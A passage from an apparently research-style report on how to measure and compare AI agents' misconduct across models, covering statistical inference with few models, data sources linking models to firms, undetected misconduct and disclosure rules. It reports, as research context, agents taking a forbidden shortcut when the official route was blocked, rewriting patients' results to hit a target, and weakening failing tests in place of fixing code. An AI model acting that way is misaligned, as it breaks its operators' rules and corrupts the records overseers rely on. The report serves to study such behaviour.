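A small follow-up suggests that the two models provide at least partly separate evidence. When the researchers blocked the official route on three of the tasks, Gemini Pro took the shortcut in 7 of 9 runs and Gemini Flash in 6 of 9. With a reminder to follow policy, the count fell to 0 of 9 for Pro but only to 4 of 9 for Flash.

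The gap was positive on all seven tasks, so a firm choosing among these ten models for similar work has good reason to take it seriously. According to the paper, its analyses do not establish a general effect of model family. It is also unclear whether Google's training is responsible for the gap.

### Clustering by model or by developer

Analysts usually handle dependent observations by clustering them, which means sorting the data into groups, allowing any pattern of dependence within a group, and assuming that the groups are independent. MacKinnon and colleagues advise never using groups finer than the level at which the treatment was assigned. If retailers decide one by one to replace Model A with Model B, that level is the retailer. If the treatment is a training method, the level is the model, or the developer if the developer trains all its models that way.

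Clustering too finely makes the results look much too certain, while clustering too coarsely wastes information and can leave so few clusters that the method becomes unreliable. Clustering by developer also assumes that different developers' models are independent, which the research on correlated errors gives reason to doubt.

Clustering is still necessary when each model has its own constant, because the constant captures only the model's average effect. If an update makes Model B treat customers' photographs as suspect, for example, furniture shops, which ask for photographs, will be affected more than software sellers. Where the same retailer appears with several models, the analyst can cluster by both retailer and model, although the theory behind this is less settled.

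With few treated groups, the standard errors can be very inaccurate. Alvarez and colleagues simulated data with no treatment effect and 100 untreated units, then ran a standard test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time.

| Treated units | False alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 4 | 16% |
| 5 | 15% |

With one treated unit, the equation fits that unit perfectly. Its residual is zero, so the standard-error formula behaves as if the unit had no noise. The same happens in a comparison of changes before and after a date if the analyst clusters by unit and only one unit is treated.

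In the example of five models, suppose B and D refuse on average 3 more valid claims per 100 than the others, and the analyst correctly estimates the standard error at 1.37 from the spread of the five models. The difference is then 2.2 standard errors. Five models and two group averages leave three degrees of freedom, for which the cutoff is 3.18, so the difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level, and the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 7.4. The familiar cutoff of 1.96, which the difference would pass, is for large samples.

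### Methods for a few treated models

MacKinnon and colleagues recommend the wild cluster bootstrap for routine use. It randomly flips the signs of whole groups' residuals to create artificial data sets in which the treatment has no effect, then checks how unusual the real estimate is compared with the estimates from those data sets. Alvarez and colleagues show that with many untreated units, a version of this bootstrap is equivalent to a test that flips the signs of the treated units' effects, so there are few possible patterns when few units are treated. Five treated models give 32 patterns, and each has a mirror image that is just as extreme, so the p-value can't be below 2/32, or about 0.06. At least six treated models are needed to get below 0.05. *Randomization Inference* (2024) adds that with few groups, the bootstrap seems to require the groups to be quite alike in measured characteristics.

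Conley and Taber's method works even with one treated unit because it uses the untreated units to estimate how much noise to expect. Suppose a developer retrains Model B in July to close cases faster, and its rate of wrong refusals rises by 3 more than the average change at 40 other models. If 2 of those 40 moved by at least 3 from the average in either direction, the p-value is 2/40, or 0.05. This calculation assumes that B is no noisier than the others. Ferman and Pinto's version adjusts for size, but estimating the adjustment requires many comparison models, and even 40 comparable models is optimistic.

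Another option is to compare B's change in July with its own changes in earlier months. This requires no other models, but it does require a long record in which B's normal month-to-month variation stayed about the same. Developers keep replacing their models, so many models will be retired before they have such a record.

Better data may be easier to get than better statistics. If a developer trained six base models both with and without the reward for speed, the two versions in each pair would share their training data and most of their peculiarities, which would cancel out in the comparison. If refusals rose in all six pairs, a two-sided sign-flip test would give a p-value of 2/64, or about 0.03. If one developer did all the training, though, the result might not hold for other developers.

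### Hierarchical models and their priors

A hierarchical model treats the models' effects as draws from a wider population:

$$\mu_m = a + bT_m + u_m, \qquad u_m \sim N(0, \sigma_u^2)$$

$T_m$ is 1 if model $m$ had the special training and 0 if not, $b$ is the effect of the training, and $u_m$ is everything else specific to the model. Including $u_m$ correctly places the uncertainty at the level of the model. An analyst can also add an effect for each developer, as with the nested effects for families and versions.

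$\sigma_u$ is hard to estimate from so few models. If the estimate from the five models in the example is 1.5, a 95% interval for the true value runs from about 0.85 to 5.6. The result of a Bayesian analysis then depends heavily on the prior, a statement of which values were plausible before seeing the data. The table shows the interval for an estimated training effect of 3 if the prior fixes $\sigma_u$ at one value.

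| Assumed $\sigma_u$ | 95% interval for the training effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 4.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.3 to 5.7 |
| 3 | −2.4 to 8.4 |

The five models are compatible with all three rows, so a developer defending its training could choose the last row and a critic could choose the first. A prior is more convincing if it comes from other evidence, such as how much earlier models differed when developers trained them the same way. An effect for each developer needs a prior too, and with only three developers the estimates would stay close to that prior.

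### What an honest report would contain

A report on the five models should give the comparison of A and B separately from the claim about training, and state the uncertainty of each. It should list every model's rate, developer and number of retailers, along with any known shared weights or distillation, so that readers can see how many independent cases there are. If it uses a permutation test, it should state the smallest possible p-value. Otherwise a reader may take a p-value of 0.10 as weak evidence when it was the strongest result the test could give.

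Alvarez and colleagues suggest reporting the p-values from every method whose assumptions seem reasonable. Using the largest one is safe if at least one method is valid, but a method that can never reject anything shouldn't be included. Jo and colleagues similarly recommend deciding in advance which similarities to treat as expected, justifying the choice of models, and checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices. For a hierarchical model, this means showing the results under several priors.

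The analyst should also repeat the estimate leaving out each model in turn, and then each developer. If the effect of training falls from 3 to 0.5 without Model D, the finding depends mostly on Model D. If only one model had the training, the estimate cannot be calculated without that model, and MacKinnon and colleagues say that such an estimate should probably not be believed.

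## Records that link a model to a firm's conduct

To compare models' rates of wrong refusals, an analyst has to know which retailers used which model and which of their refusals were wrong. No public dataset appears to record both. Several record one or the other, so joining two of them is probably the quickest way to begin.

A usable dataset would contain six things about each firm:

- The firm's identity, so that the analyst can match it to other records.
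- The exact model and version, and the company that hosts it, since one model name can cover quite different services, as Li, He and colleagues argue in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026).
- The dates when the firm started and stopped using each version.
- The task that the firm gave the model.
- The incentives in force, such as a refund target, and the dates when they changed.
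- A measure of conduct that does not come from the agent. In one laboratory test, an agent rewrote patients' results to meet a target, and an agent that does that could also rewrite its log of refusals.

The table scores eight existing sources.

| Source | Firm | Model and version | Dates | Task | Incentives | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company payments (Ramp) | Yes | Vendor only | Yes | No | No | No |
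| Public usage totals (OpenRouter) | Largest apps only | Yes | By week | Broad category | No | No |
| Public code co-written by Claude (GitHub) | Developer, sometimes company | Usually | Yes | Coding | Partly | The code itself |
| Microsoft's Copilot logs | Developer | Tool only | Yes | Coding | No | Public code only |
| US government inventory | Agency | Vendor only | Start only | Yes | No | No |
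| UK transparency records | Public body | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| AI incident databases | Usually | Sometimes | Yes | Usually | Rarely | If reported |
| Complaint and penalty records | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Rarely | If detected |

The biggest gap in these records is information about incentives. Listed American companies publish the measures that determine their top executives' bonuses, but those measures are only distantly related to the instructions a refund agent receives.

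### Payments and usage

Ramp's payment records show whom a firm paid, when and how much. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) compares firms' payments to OpenAI and Anthropic with their payments to freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr from 2021 to 2025. Among the firms that had depended most on freelancers, each one-dollar drop in freelance spending came with a rise of about three cents in AI spending. If a retailer adopts a model and drops its freelance support staff in the same quarter, either change could affect its refunds, but the payment records would at least show that both happened.

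Spending records would not show which model the retailer used. Stevens even had to leave out Google, Meta and Microsoft because it was hard to tell what firms had spent on those companies' AI products. Ramp economists wrote or co-wrote both Stevens's paper and the study of AI adopters' hiring by Kharazian and colleagues, and an outsider would need Ramp's help to repeat either one. Surveys are a poor substitute because their results vary so widely. Kharazian and colleagues cite estimates from around the end of 2025 that put the share of American firms using AI at 18% or 78%, depending on the question and who answered.

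OpenRouter's logs record the model, the host, the time, the amount of text and whether the model used tools, but the company doesn't tell outsiders who the customer is. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) used anonymized records and never saw what users wrote. To find out what people used the models for, they relied on software that had sorted about 0.25% of requests into categories such as programming and translation.

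Anyone can use OpenRouter's weekly totals for each model. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, rebuilt the series back to February 2024, mostly from 437 archived web pages. A typical leading version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, mainly because the applications that used it moved to other models. An annual survey of which model firms use could therefore miss several switches. But OpenRouter's customers probably switch more readily than most, and large companies with negotiated contracts don't appear in its data.

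The public rankings also name the largest applications, which an analyst could match to complaints. But the series that Zhang, Zhang and Xu assembled has no application data from mid-May to mid-September 2026, a period that includes the whole suspension of Fable 5.

### Code that names its model

The best public records linking a model to its work are in software. Claude Code can add a line to a commit (a saved set of changes to a project's files) that identifies its model, such as "claude-opus-4". The study of Fable 5's suspension relied on this line. For *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, Quispe and Xu (2026) collected 7.8 million commits with such a line, made by 185,517 authors between January 2025 and January 2026. They did not use the identifiers to compare models.

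These data identify developers better than firms, although a company sometimes owns the project. They cover only public code and miss tools that leave no trace. In Quispe and Xu's sample of developers, Claude co-wrote 21.7% of commits and seven rival tools together co-wrote 0.8%. The rivals' figure is a minimum, because accepting their autocomplete suggestions may leave no sign.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines public activity by over 100,000 developers with Microsoft's confidential logs, which count each subscriber's requests to the tools in GitHub Copilot. For other companies' tools, it relies on public clues, such as a settings file that Claude Code reads. These sources show which tool a developer used, but not always which model the tool ran. For example, GitHub did not publish which model versions its autonomous agent used during the study.

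They also worried that some apparent non-users were using AI privately, so they took their comparison group from exactly one year earlier. That wouldn't work well for comparing two current models, because developers a year earlier had only the models available then. They could judge software quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. Their data also exclude code that users later deleted, which may include some of the worst code.

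### Government registers

American federal agencies publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office, lists the possible fields, including the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, its start date and the vendor's name. None of them is for the model or its version. Agencies may report routine uses, such as drafting documents or writing code, as a group. The Defense Department is exempt, so the inventory can't show when the Pentagon's various systems stopped using Claude.

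Changes in such a list may reflect changes in reporting. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries, 105% more than the year before according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports a rise of nearly 70%, which implies a higher count for 2024, and attributes part of the rise to NASA disclosing more of its research.

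Britain's register is more useful. The template in the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) has fields for each model's name and version, and the government archives old records, so an analyst could compare them to estimate when a model was replaced. In October 2025 the science and technology department, DSIT, published a record for GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about government services. The record lists the model as "eu.anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-20250514-v1:0", a version dated 14 May 2025, and names Amazon as the host.

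A minister added in an answer that month that earlier versions of the chatbot had used OpenAI's models (Parallel Parliament, *Electronic Government*, 2025). The change of models is therefore documented, but the government was still developing the chatbot and may have changed much else between tests. DSIT's record describes how the team checked the chatbot's answers but gives no error rates.

### Incidents, complaints and penalties

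The public AI Incident Database collects mostly news reports of harm involving AI and lists the alleged developer and deployer. News reports and court records often don't identify the model. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), for example, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal noted that Air Canada provided no information about the nature of the chatbot.

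Incident databases also don't record how much each model is used. If Model B has ten reports and Model A has one, Model B may behave worse, or it may handle ten times as many claims.

Complaint records cover more ordinary conduct. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's public database lists complaints about financial companies by firm, date, product and problem. The Federal Trade Commission is one of the places that take complaints about retailers, but it shares individual reports mainly with law enforcement. Violation Tracker, a public database from the research group Good Jobs First, lists penalties that companies have paid. A penalty may come years after the conduct, when the company has replaced its model several times. None of the three sources has a field for the AI model.

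### Several models at once, and hidden ones

If a firm uses several models for the same job, the analyst can weight each model effect by its share of the work:

$$y_{ft} = \sum_m w_{fmt}\,\mu_m + \phi_f + \tau_t + \varepsilon_{ft}$$

Here $w_{fmt}$ is the share of claims that model $m$ handles at firm $f$ in period $t$. Spending is a bad measure of this share. If a retailer spends $900 on a model that costs 10 cents per claim and $100 on one that costs 1 cent, the cheaper model receives a tenth of the money but handles 10,000 of the 19,000 claims, or 53%.

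Sometimes the retailer doesn't know which model it is using either, because it bought a finished agent from a supplier that doesn't disclose the model. In that case, only the supplier's records can show when the model changed. Those records would be valuable because a supplier may change the model for all its customers on the same day.

If nobody will disclose when a firm switched models, an analyst might infer the date. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) could not observe which German gas stations had adopted pricing software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices, such as how often they changed them, and then studied profit margins. The measure used to date the switch has to differ from the outcome being studied. If an analyst dates a switch by a jump in refusals, refusals will appear to jump at the switch even if the models are identical.

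### Misconduct that nobody notices

Complaints and penalties reveal only the misconduct that somebody detects. Let $y_{fm}$ be the true rate of wrong refusals at firm $f$ with model $m$, and $d_{fm}$ the share of them that come to light. The recorded rate is:

$$r_{fm} = d_{fm}\,y_{fm}$$

Suppose that both quantities are a firm part multiplied by a model part, so that $y_{fm} = \phi_f\mu_m$ and $d_{fm} = d_f d_m$. Taking logarithms gives:

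$$\log r_{fm} = (\log \mu_m + \log d_m) + (\log \phi_f + \log d_f)$$

Some firms have customers who rarely complain. That lowers the firm part, $d_f$, but the firm keeps those customers when it switches models, so the comparison between models is still correct. The model part, $d_m$, is a worse problem because it changes at every switch along with the model's conduct. A model that writes polite, plausible refusals may draw few complaints however often it is wrong, and observing more switches would not correct the error.

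For example, suppose Models A and B each refuse 200 valid claims. Customers complain about 60 of A's refusals and 20 of B's, so A appears to wrongly refuse three times as many claims. The analyst checks a random fifth of all refusals against the order records and finds 40 wrong refusals by each model. Customers had complained about 12 of A's and 4 of B's, so the detection rates are 30% and 10%. Dividing the total complaints by these rates gives 200 wrong refusals for each model.

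The analyst could apply the same rates at firms that don't allow an audit, if their customers complain about as often as customers of the audited firms do. But B's detection rate of 4 out of 40 is a rough estimate. Its 95% interval runs from about 3% to 24%, so B's true total could be from about 80 to 700.

People who check the refusals shouldn't know which model made them, because a newspaper story about Model B could lead them to check B's refusals more closely. Software that checks the agent can cause a similar problem. DSIT's record for GOV.UK Chat lists only one language model, which both writes answers and helps check them. If the team replaced it, the chatbot's mistakes and its ability to catch them would change together.

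### What an analyst could study first

Code is the most practical place to start, because the work is public and often records which model was used. An automated scanner can search for passwords left in the code and for known security flaws, but these are usually signs of carelessness. A better sign of misconduct would be an agent weakening a failing test instead of repairing the program. A project's files often show whether it runs automated tests on each change, which is the closest thing to a visible incentive in any of these sources, though it isn't quite a target.

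Developers sometimes have good reasons to change a test, so people would have to review a sample of the changes, without seeing the model's name, to judge which were improper. If one model improperly weakened tests in 1% of commits and another in 2%, an analyst would need about 2,300 commits from each for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. The analyst would need more than that because commits by the same developer are not independent, but millions of commits are available.

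Customer complaints are closer to the original question. The method that Kharazian and colleagues used to link Ramp's payments to workforce records could also link payments to complaints about lenders. An analyst could then check whether complaints change after a lender switches its payments from one AI developer to another. This check could compare developers but not versions of a model, and a lender may pay for AI that never deals with customers.

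Pricing is the easiest conduct for outsiders to observe, since anyone can record prices from a website every day without relying on an agent to report them. Misconduct is harder to identify, because a high price may reflect high costs, and evidence of collusion requires data on competitors too. Studies of pricing will probably have to wait until firms disclose which model sets their prices.

### What the rules require

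Neither European nor American rules generally require a firm to name the model behind a decision about a customer.

The EU's AI Act has a public register for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. A retailer's refund agent would not normally count as one. Under the Act's *Annex VIII*, the provider of a high-risk system must register details including its own name and the system's trade name and purpose, but the original list has no separate item for the underlying model. An amendment in July 2026 shortened the list without adding to it. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), companies must still register systems in high-risk fields that they have judged not to be high-risk themselves, but with less information. A European Parliament summary says the aim was to reduce compliance costs. The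 amendment also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths or violations of fundamental rights. A wrongly refused refund would rarely qualify, and the article doesn't itself list what a report must contain.

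Regulators can learn more in private. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), if a national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the EU's AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. For systems it supervises directly, the AI Office can also order companies to give it access and to keep their data. An authority could use these powers to find out which model a firm used, but it must protect confidential information, so researchers might never see the answer.

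California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. These are dangers such as losing control of a model and do not include unfair treatment of customers. Federal crash reporting is a better American precedent. Since 2021, safety regulators have required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving, and the public data include a field for the software version. Companies can ask the regulator to withhold the version as confidential business information.

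### Reasons for secrecy, and what to disclose

Firms have some good reasons not to name their models. A fraudster who knows which version handles a shop's refunds can practice on the same version at home until a false claim succeeds. A list of models and their shares of the work would also show competitors how the firm keeps its costs down. The British guidance lists gaming, cyberattack and lost trade secrets as risks, and allows public bodies to leave out details. But it calls obscurity "a weak cyber security defence" and says its questions are general enough to protect suppliers' designs.

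Developers can also fairly object that if a regulator published complaints grouped by model without adjusting for the firms, it would repeat the mistake of ranking models by their average conduct. Customers' messages also contain personal details that neither a firm nor a developer should publish.

The most useful disclosure would be a dated log, for each customer-facing task, of the model identifier, the host and the share of cases that each model handled. The estimate in the British guidance is that most teams can write a record in three to five hours once they have the information, and those records cover far more than this log would. Firms could publish the log six months late. On OpenRouter, at least, most leading versions have lost much of their share by then, so the delay would protect many firms from fraudsters and would hinder research little. A firm that still used the old version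 could ask for a longer delay.

Information about incentives is more sensitive, and firms are unlikely to publish their refund targets. They could instead keep dated copies of each agent's instructions and scoring rules, and give auditors or approved researchers confidential access to them. The study of banks' audit partners also relied on confidential records.
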